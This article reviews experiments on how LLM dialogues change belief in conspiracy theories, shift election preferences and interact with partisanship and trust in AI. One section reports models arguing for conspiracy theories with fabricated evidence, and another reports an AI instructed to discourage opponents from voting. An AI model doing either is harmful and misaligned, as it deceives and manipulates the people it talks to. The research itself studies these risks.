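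In the first of the 2024 experiments, with 774 American believers, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo than after a control conversation. In the debunking group, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second experiment with slightly different questions, the effect was 12.3 points. Participants in both experiments knew they were talking to an AI.

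The effect also lasted. Costello and colleagues contacted the participants of the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no detectable return toward the original belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. In the large British experiments on political issues, by contrast, only about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. One possible reason is that people often hear new arguments about taxes or immigration, but rarely hear a new defence of a moon landing theory.

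A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the LLM's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1.2% of participants named a plot that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The dialogues did not detectably lower their belief in it. This group was far too small for a precise estimate, but the result is what one would expect if participants were responding to evidence.

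### Removing one feature at a time

The LLM might also persuade people because it seems neutral, is patient and friendly, or writes so much. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 believers in total. The first, with 1,290 people, compared the standard dialogue with seven altered versions.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
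|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| LLM told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| LLM told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the LLM would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the participant described the evidence | 10.3 |
| LLM told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

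Only the version without facts and arguments did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. The LLM still told participants that their theory was false, but it made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it offered analogies and sympathy, and usually asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Even the 3.8-point drop in belief in this version may be partly regression to the mean.

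The instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. Reply length seems to matter less, since the short version had about half as many words as the standard one and a third fewer claims, yet belief fell at least as far. A few relevant facts may be enough for a believer who relies on two or three pieces of evidence.

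The null results are less conclusive than they appear in the table. Each comparison with the standard dialogue could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. Presenting the exchange as a debate, for example, could make the dialogue a quarter less effective without the experiment detecting it.

In the second experiment, with 903 believers, some participants received a single message about their theory instead of a dialogue. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after the full dialogue and 1.4 in the control group. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message retained 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The LLM had read each participant's reasons beforehand and answered them in the message.

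Methods other than supplying counterevidence may also work. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), believers held their theory less strongly after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on its uncertainties. This is consistent with *Just the Facts*, whose fact-free version also excluded reasoning and so did not test guided reflection.

### Confidence, importance and friends who agree

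The rating from 0 to 100 measures only confidence, but a belief can be strong in other ways. A person may be certain that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone but rarely think about it. In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues therefore also asked participants before the conversations how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, whether friends and family agreed with it, and what they made of the counterarguments they had already heard. The average effect of the dialogue was about 13 points, and the table shows how much that effect changed with each one-SD increase in a given trait.

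| Trait | Change in the effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the theory | −0.9 | −3.8 to 2.0 |
| Importance of the theory | −2.4 | −5.4 to 0.6 |
| Friends and family agree | −1.8 | −4.8 to 1.2 |
| Has heard many counterarguments | −0.7 | −3.5 to 2.1 |
| Found earlier counterarguments weak | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.6 |
| Religiosity | −0.9 | −3.9 to 2.0 |

Five of the six intervals include zero, so none of those five traits reliably changed the effect. But the intervals are wide. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 4 points per SD, or more than 8 points between someone one SD above the average and someone one SD below it. Among participants in the top quarter for agreement by friends and family, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points, which is substantial but little more than half of the average effect. All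 six estimates are negative, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same participants and the traits probably overlap.

Confidence itself seems to matter little. In the 2024 data, the effect followed a U-shaped curve across initial confidence rather than declining steadily, but allowing for the curve explained only another 0.2% of the variation in outcomes. A test that fits a straight line, like the one in *Just the Facts*, could easily miss such a curve. Both papers also excluded everyone whose initial confidence was below 50, and participants in *Just the Facts* started at about 81 on average, so these tests mostly compare fairly confident people with very confident ones.

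A belief that is important to someone appears to be harder to shift than one they are merely confident in. In the 2024 experiments, the more important people said their theory was to them, the less their belief in it fell, although the effect was still 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4) among those who chose the highest level of importance. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among the rest, but that difference was not statistically significant.

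Beliefs tied to identity and prejudice are a harder test. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. A debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief compared with both an unrelated conversation and a bare statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them somewhat more favourably.

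The only clear result in the table is that people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their beliefs less than others did. If those arguments really had been poor, a good one should have surprised these people and changed their beliefs more. The result therefore suggests that the question partly measures a habit of dismissing counterarguments. Having heard many counterarguments made no detectable difference, so repeated exposure does not seem to have made the believers in this sample resistant.

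Even this result is uncertain. Its p-value was .017, but the researchers tested about a dozen moderators. With that many tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is about 19%. Costello and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an interaction and no interaction. It was 0.84, which very slightly favours no interaction.

New beliefs might be easier to change, because believers have had less time to collect evidence and defend them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated conversation, dialogues with Google's Gemini lowered belief by 7.0 points among 472 people with conspiratorial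 views of the first event and by 7.5 points among 1,042 people with such views of the second.

These effects are about half as large as those for older theories. A likely reason is that the LLM had fewer facts to work with. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it relied less on evidence than it did with older theories and more on advising people to be patient and consult credible sources. The experiments also used different models and recruited different people, so the comparison is rough.

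Stronger believers were no harder to persuade here either. After the assassination attempt on Trump, initial belief made no detectable difference to how much belief fell. After Kirk's murder, each additional 10 points of initial belief was associated with a further drop in belief of about 1.6 points. Part of that pattern may be because these samples included people whose views an LLM had classified as only possibly conspiratorial, some of whom had less room to fall.

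### Resistance in the transcripts

The conversations themselves are less encouraging. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) reanalysed the transcripts from the 2024 experiments, combining statistical modelling with a qualitative study of what participants wrote. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they report that resistance played a central role among the people most invested in their theory. Some of these participants thought the LLM was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others objected to arguing with a machine at all.

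This is compatible with a large average effect, because people's responses varied a great deal. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants to explain why the LLM had or had not persuaded them. Excluding the version without facts, they analysed 1,058 answers, of which 474 (45%) came from people whose rating had stayed the same or gone up. Since the average fall was 11 points, those who did lower their rating must have lowered it by around 20 points on average.

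The people who did not change their minds complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the LLM was biased. These complaints are hard to interpret, because a person who has decided to keep a belief will look for a reason to reject the argument. Similarly, an angry reply in the transcripts may show only that someone was not persuaded, rather than why.

Wardle and colleagues also warn that the dialogues may have strengthened the beliefs of some participants who resisted. Because some ratings rise by chance, researchers would need to test this by comparing the share of people whose ratings rose after a debunking dialogue with the share after a control conversation. The closest evidence is in the 2024 paper, where Costello and colleagues used machine learning to look for groups that responded differently. The model predicted that belief would fall in every group, by between 6.6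 and 20.5 points. No identifiable type of participant became more convinced on average, although some individuals may have.

The most committed believers may also drop out before anyone can measure their response. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people assigned to the debunking dialogue dropped out, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Counting all the dropouts as unchanged reduces the effect only slightly, to 12.5 points. People who would never join an online study are a larger gap in the evidence. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested people who are active in conspiracy groups or events, so the old expectation that committed believers can't be persuaded has not been refuted for that group.

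### AI that argues for the conspiracy

An LLM can also use the same kind of conversation to promote a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against the theory. In most versions, the instructions allowed the LLM to invent evidence.

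| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o raised and lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount, unless it had to stick to accurate claims. One participant initially rated their belief that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft at 49. Standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for the theory, and the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which an LLM corrected the false claims. This case was extreme, but participants who talked to the version of GPT-4o without safeguards also ended up below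 their original rating after an LLM corrected the false claims, by 5.8 points on average.

When the same version of GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with only 7% when it argued for one, a difference that does not appear in the averages. The LLM persuaded many people that a theory might be true, but it more often persuaded people to abandon a theory outright.

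Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. GPT-4o still had some effect, because an LLM can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Among the people it was supposed to convince, belief in their theory fell by 14 points.

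Studying people who are unsure makes it possible to compare arguments for conspiracy theories with arguments against them. If an LLM had argued against the theories with believers and for them with sceptics, any difference in the results might have come from the people rather than the direction of the argument. People near the middle have similar room to move either way, and random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

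The same decision makes comparisons with believers difficult. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, belief fell by 12 points from an average starting point of 55. Among the committed believers in the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 12 to 17 points relative to the control group. In both cases, the drop was about a fifth of the starting level. This doesn't show that conviction makes no difference, because the experiments used different models and samples, and the unsure participants could talk for up to ten turns instead of three. Participants also counted as unsure based on their view of a single theory. Somebody who is certain about a plot to kill President Kennedy could enter the study as undecided about chemicals from aircraft, so the experiment does not separate doubters from believers.

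There was no control group either. The difference between the two directions is still a sound causal estimate, and for GPT-4o without safeguards it was about 26 points. But splitting it into a rise of 14 and a fall of 12 is correct only if belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, the true effects would be a rise of about 15 and a fall of about 11.

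Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. Across all four experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated a difference between the two directions of 39.1 points for the most easily persuaded quarter and 17.5 for the least easily persuaded. Attitudes toward AI were the strongest personal predictors, while religiosity again did not reliably predict persuasion. The difference also varied by theory, at 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the idea that the government hides alien technology at Area 51, an American air base.

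Studies have not yet tested whether an LLM could convince a firm sceptic or make a believer more extreme. Sceptics presumably have more counterarguments than undecided people. A scale that ends at 100 leaves little room to record an increase among believers, so a study would need to measure something else, such as how important the theory becomes to them or what they are prepared to do about it.

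### Who acts on an AI's request

Becoming more convinced of a theory did not make the unsure participants much more willing to promote it. In the last of the four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory rose by about 9 percentage points after Claude argued for it and by about the same after Grok did, but both increases fell just short of statistical significance. After an LLM argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points. People may be reluctant to publicly endorse a claim they have only just begun to find plausible.

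This explanation fits the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, meaning those who rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale. A strong prior belief therefore made people more responsive to the AI, as long as it asked them to act on that belief.

In the first of the two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. It also made participants 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition rather than switch it to another charity. Both figures average supporters and non-supporters together, so the effect on signing was presumably larger among supporters.

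Information seems to explain little of this. In the first experiment, the versions of the conversation that people said taught them most also changed attitudes most (r = 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15). In the second, an LLM that supplied facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies tested. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. This makes sense if most of the extra signers were already convinced and had little need for more facts about the issue.

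Signing a petition to protect trees or improve the treatment of pigs, two of the causes included, takes a minute or two and is very different from acting on a conspiracy theory. The closest evidence comes from the second of the 2024 debunking experiments, in which Costello and colleagues asked believers whether they would join a protest in support of their theory. Few said they would, even in the control group, and the dialogue did not significantly reduce the number. Neither set of experiments tested whether an AI that took the believers' side could increase it.

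## Party identity and polarization

Many people think of their political party as a group they belong to and dislike its opponents. Warming to the other party's presidential candidate is therefore a bigger step than giving up the belief that the moon landings were faked, which a person can do without changing political sides. Political scientists have two theories about how partisans respond to an argument for the other side, and the theories lead to different predictions about how well an AI could persuade them.

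According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people reason toward conclusions they already want to reach, so partisans readily accept arguments for their own side and look for flaws in arguments for the other. If so, an AI that argues for the opposing party should persuade them very little, and might even push them further away, an effect political scientists call backlash. Affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters, should make people even more resistant.

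In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people of all parties move in the direction of an argument, and by similar amounts. Democrats and Republicans who read the same case for a higher minimum wage both become more supportive of raising it, so the gap between them stays about the same. Partisans may dislike an argument and call it weak but still be slightly persuaded by it.

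What counts as a similar amount depends on the scale. Bayes' rule describes how someone should revise a belief in light of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A supporter who moves less than an opponent in response to an argument isn't necessarily reasoning differently. Suppose three people all give an argument a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning they judge the evidence to be 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who thought the claim 20% likely moves to 27%, someone at 50% moves to 60%, and someone at 90% moves to 93%. They move by 7, 10 and 3 points, even though they gave the argument equal weight. Attitude scales don't measure probability, but they have ceiling effects, which can also make supporters move less.

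### Experiments before AI

The best-known evidence for backlash comes from 1979, when Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students summaries of two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study on their own side more convincing and reported that their views had become more extreme. But the researchers had asked the students how their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. Andrew Guess and Coppock later randomly assigned people to arguments about the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, and found no backlash.

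Research on advertising also supported Coppock's view. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which a total of 34,000 people watched campaign advertisements or something unrelated. The advertisements changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with little difference between Democrats, Republicans and independents. However, with an average effect that small, even a twofold difference between the parties is very hard to detect. AI conversations have larger effects, which makes such differences easier to detect.

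### Three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to an LLM before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and explained why. About half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead. The LLM then argued for one of the two candidates, picked at random, and participants rated their preference again.

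Every participant talked to an AI that argued for one of two candidates, so the main result is the difference in final ratings between the two groups. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a version that had to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Difference between the two groups (points) | Difference when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
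| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

These figures combine movement in both directions, so they are about twice the effect of a single AI. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved the average participant about 5 points from their starting position. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of roughly 10 points among people who heard the case for the candidate they liked less. The two figures can both be right because the average also includes people who already supported the AI's candidate, and they moved less.

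Americans show the same pattern. Gabriela Czarnek, quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, says the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Donald Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* puts the shift among likely Harris voters at 1.5 points. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that people who already favoured the AI's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

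Part of this contrast probably comes from ceiling effects and regression to the mean, which make opponents look more persuadable and supporters less so. Without a control group, the researchers can't remove this distortion from the separate figures for opponents and supporters.

Comparing the two AIs within each party avoids the problem. In the US data, the difference between them was about 2.1 points among people one SD closer to Harris than average and 3.7 among people one SD closer to Trump. Both sides moved in the direction of the argument, as Coppock would predict, but by somewhat different amounts (p = .038). In Canada and Poland, the amounts did not differ significantly between the two sides.

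The American gap may have more to do with the arguments than with the voters. Trump voters had room to shift mainly when the AI argued for Harris, and Harris voters when it argued for Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that AIs promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Good evidence for Trump may have been harder to find on the issues that mattered to Harris voters.

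The clearest evidence against backlash comes from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, because Lin and colleagues compared people with strong views against a control group. Among 99 people who rated their support below 20 out of 100, an AI arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 people above 80, an AI arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The AI shifted even strong views, although psychedelics don't divide Americans along party lines as clearly as a presidential election does.

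One group did move away from the candidate the AI argued for. In Poland, when the AI argued for Karol Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. Motivated reasoning would predict this reaction from Nawrocki's opponents instead. The weak case for him may have disappointed his supporters, or the shift may be regression to the mean.

### Warmer feelings and firmer voting intentions

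Changing someone's preference between two candidates doesn't always change how they feel about the parties. In the US, which candidate the AI promoted made no detectable difference to people's feelings toward Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, however, the pro-Carney AI left participants 2.2 points warmer toward the Liberals than the pro-Poilievre AI did, and the pro-Poilievre AI left them 3.9 points warmer toward the Conservatives. In Poland, the AIs made people 4.5 to 5.1 points warmer toward the promoted candidate's voters.

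The American AIs also had instructions to encourage supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. Supporters rated themselves about 2 points more likely to vote after talking to their own candidate's AI than after talking to the opposing candidate's. Among those who had not already said they were certain to vote, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Neither AI detectably lowered opponents' intention to vote. As in the petition experiments, the AIs changed opinions mainly among opponents and prompted action mainly among supporters.

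More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered a second survey. On average, they had kept about a third of their initial shift in candidate preference (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%). The figure would be a quarter if everyone who dropped out had returned to their starting point. This estimate relates each person's later change to their immediate change. Comparing the two groups directly gave a similar figure, 26% of the original effect, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

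Lin and colleagues also tested what made the shift in preference last. The shift did not clearly fade sooner among people who followed election news closely, even though they kept hearing other arguments. Whether participants could remember anything about the conversation also made no clear difference.

### Why Americans moved less

The effect in Canada and Poland was more than three times as large as in the US. Senior author David Rand told 404 Media that Americans already knew both candidates well and had heard a lot about the campaign, whereas Canadian campaigns start only shortly before the vote. If people respond mainly to new information, those who have already heard most of the arguments will change their views less. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes the people who knew least about politics as the most persuadable, which fits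 this explanation.

Part of the gap comes from study design. The American figure averages conversations about policy, where the effect was about 3.8 points, with conversations about the candidates' personal qualities, where it was about 2.0. The Canadians and Poles discussed policy. For policy conversations alone, the effect in Canada and Poland was about two and a half times as large as in the United States.

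Stronger partisanship could explain the rest equally well. In the US, participants' initial preferences and the experimental conditions together accounted for 94% of the variation in final preferences, compared with 79% in both Canada and Poland. American opinions were clearly more settled, but this could be because people had heard all the arguments or because they were loyal to a party. The Massachusetts result favours Rand's explanation. Among people with moderate views on psychedelics, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Americans can evidently change their views a lot on a subject they know less about, although this one also involved less party loyalty.

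To look for other moderators, Lin and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find where the treatment effect differs most. They included 19 characteristics for Canada and 18 for Poland, among them candidate preference, ideology and warmth toward each side. In Canada the most useful predictor was trust in AI, while in Poland it was age, with smaller effects among older people. The analysis was exploratory, and a low rank does not show that a characteristic has no influence. Still, one would expect partisanship to rank first if it were the main barrier to persuasion.

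### When supporters moved more

A result from older LLMs fits Coppock's theory less well. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), Americans read messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 supporting a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. The average effects were 3.6 and 1.8 points. Across both experiments combined, the messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans, which implies that strong Republicans hardly moved. People who already supported the policies also moved more, the reverse of the pattern in the elections.

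The party difference was similar for messages written by ordinary people, so it wasn't peculiar to AI. The experiments tested only arguments for restrictions, so the result could mean that Republicans are less persuadable or that these particular arguments appealed to Democratic values. A short message also can't respond to a reader's objections, while the AI in the election experiments had information about participants' views and could respond to them.

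Newer models can persuade people toward either liberal or conservative positions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, LLMs argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the AI's side, compared with a control group.

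| Persuader | Tuition for illegal immigrants (percentage points) | Against a higher minimum wage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The figure for the minimum wage video comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The two issues differ by about 7 points on average, more than the best and worst models differ on either issue. The share who change sides also depends on how many people started close to the dividing line, so this difference doesn't show that left-wing arguments work better.

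In the second experiment, newer models always argued against the participant's view. Chen and colleagues report that the results largely held across both issues and for participants on both sides. Instructions to rely on information made GPT-4.1 about 4 points less persuasive in the first experiment, while the other three models were slightly more persuasive with them.

### An AI that seems to be on the other side

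In most of these experiments, participants had little reason to regard the AI as a political opponent. American participants in the election experiments were told that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although Nature Asia describes the people in these experiments as aware that it would try to persuade them. The Americans learned only afterwards that it had been instructed to promote a candidate. Partisans may have listened because the argument didn't seem to come from the other party.

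*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people think it is biased against their party. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of that belief over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the political donations of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

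Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strong warning, which reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and by 0.93 points with the milder one, which reduced persuasion by 23%. A warning that AI can be biased, without naming a direction, made no detectable difference. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their belief altogether, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning.

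The true reduction in the AI's influence may be somewhat larger. Participants were selected for holding a mistaken belief, so their average agreement with it would have fallen even without the AI, through regression to the mean. If regression accounts for 0.2 points of the fall, the strong warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%, so most of the AI's influence still remained.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the effect of the warnings between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. Affective polarization did not significantly change the effect either. They measured polarization with three statements, including one about wanting to stop spending time with a friend who turned out to support the other party.

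These null results are weak evidence. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the more and less polarized halves of the sample only if the true difference was about 0.5 points, which is more than the whole effect of the strong warning. The test also covers only the warning, so it doesn't show whether polarized people are harder for an AI to persuade without one.

The warnings also reduced persuasion among people whose mistaken belief went against their own party's position. A Republican who supports rent control, for example, read that ChatGPT leaned left and then saw it argue against rent control. Discounting a biased source is reasonable and doesn't require partisan hostility, but it doesn't explain this result well, because an argument that runs against the source's supposed bias should be more credible. The transcripts also point to motivated reasoning, since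 people who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back instead of dismissing the AI.

### National origin and partisan language

A foreign label alone seems to reduce an AI's persuasiveness less than an accusation of bias does. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, July 2026) reported an experiment in which 403 Americans debated either government surveillance or the effects of social media with an AI that took the opposite side. Half believed the AI was American (DiscoveryAI), and half believed it was Chinese (ZhengheAI). Everyone talked to GPT-4o.

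Participants moved about 10 points toward the AI's position on average, and the label made no significant difference. Before the conversation, the label lowered trust in the AI's honesty and good intentions, but not in its competence. People high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional and gets too little recognition, moved less whichever label they saw. This suggests that they resist being contradicted in general, rather than rejecting foreign AI.

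Liu and colleagues calculated that any effect of the label was probably smaller than 0.28 SD, or about 5 points. A 28% reduction like the one in the bias experiment would be about 3 points here, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Participants who saw the Chinese label also weren't told that the AI was working against them, and neither topic was about China.

An AI could also try to persuade readers by sounding like a member of their own party. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans, without naming the party, that argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Overall, messages that matched the reader's party were not significantly more persuasive.

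The two exceptions were the message claiming that elections are rigged, where matching added 4.3 points, and the one opposing vaccine mandates, where it added 3.7. Overall, readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so many can't have felt that the message came from someone in their own party. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 impersonated partisans poorly than that the source's party doesn't matter.

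### The argument or the source

The experiments suggest that polarization makes people resist a source they see as hostile more than it makes them resist the argument itself. When the AI appeared neutral, Trump voters moved toward Harris and Harris voters toward Trump, even during a highly divisive campaign. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT is biased against them, yet Trump supporters in the election experiment responded at least as much as Harris supporters. Ethan Porter, a political scientist who was not involved in that work, told Scientific American that people do not reject facts just because they conflict with prior beliefs.

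But loyalty may still weaken the argument itself. The small American effect and the unmoved Republicans in the smoking and gun experiments both fit this. To separate this effect from that of the AI's perceived bias, researchers would need to randomly vary both the side the AI argues for and the party it seems to favour, and to measure affective polarization beforehand in a much larger sample. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no group that believed the AI was biased toward their own party, so nobody knows whether such an AI would persuade partisans more than a neutral one.

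Outside an experiment, people can also refuse to talk to the AI. Participants who had read the strong warning were 0.2 SD less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If Democrats and Republicans come to use different AI systems and trust only their own, polarization could keep them from hearing opposing arguments while leaving them open to whatever their preferred AI tells them.

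## Trust in AI and in institutions

Warning people that ChatGPT is biased makes it less persuasive, so people seem to judge an AI's arguments partly by how much they trust it. But someone can trust AI systems to give accurate answers while suspecting the companies that build them of political or commercial motives. They may also trust or distrust the governments, scientists and news organisations whose findings the AI repeats. If someone trusts ChatGPT's facts but thinks health authorities lie about vaccines, it isn't obvious which attitude would matter more in a conversation with ChatGPT about vaccines.

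### What trust could change

People who trust an AI to be right may be less likely to look for mistakes or think of objections, so a weak argument could persuade them almost as well as a strong one.

Trust may also make facts more credible. Suppose an AI tells a believer in a conspiracy theory about a document that undermines it. The believer thinks there is a 90% chance that such a document would exist if the theory were false, and a 10% chance if it were true. A reliable AI mentions the document only if it exists, whereas an unreliable one will invent it if necessary. If r is the probability, in the believer's eyes, that the AI is reliable, then the likelihood ratio in favour of the theory being false is

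[0.9r + (1 − r)] / [0.1r + (1 − r)]

The table shows how far belief should fall from a starting point of 80%.

| Probability that the AI is reliable (r) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing about the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 46% |

Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and distrusts the AI hardly changes their mind, which is reasonable. But people can judge some arguments without relying on the AI's word. For example, anyone can see why a rod along the top edge of a flag would hold it out on the moon.

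Finally, trust may lead people to ask an AI for its view. Unlike political knowledge, trust in AI should increase both reception and acceptance. Experiments mostly miss its effect on reception because they assign everyone a conversation. If a conversation moves a trusting person twice as far as a distrustful one, and the trusting person is four times as likely to start a conversation, the trusting person's expected change is eight times as large. An experiment would show only the twofold difference.

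### The best estimate

The best evidence on trust in AI comes from debunking dialogues. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment of *Just the Facts* with their two experiments from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. Before describing their conspiracy theory, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

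Each additional point of trust added 2.13 points to the dialogue's effect on belief. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 1.09 to 3.16.

If two people believe the same theory equally strongly, but one chose 2 ("disagree") on the trust scale and the other chose 6 ("agree"), the dialogue should lower belief by about 8.5 points more (4 × 2.13) in the second person, with a plausible range of about 4 to 13. If it lowers belief by 13 points in someone at the middle of the scale, roughly the average effect, the drop should be about 9 points for the first person and 17 for the second.

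These are averages, and individuals vary much more. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, ratings after the standard dialogue had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Many people who distrust AI will therefore change their minds more than many who trust it.

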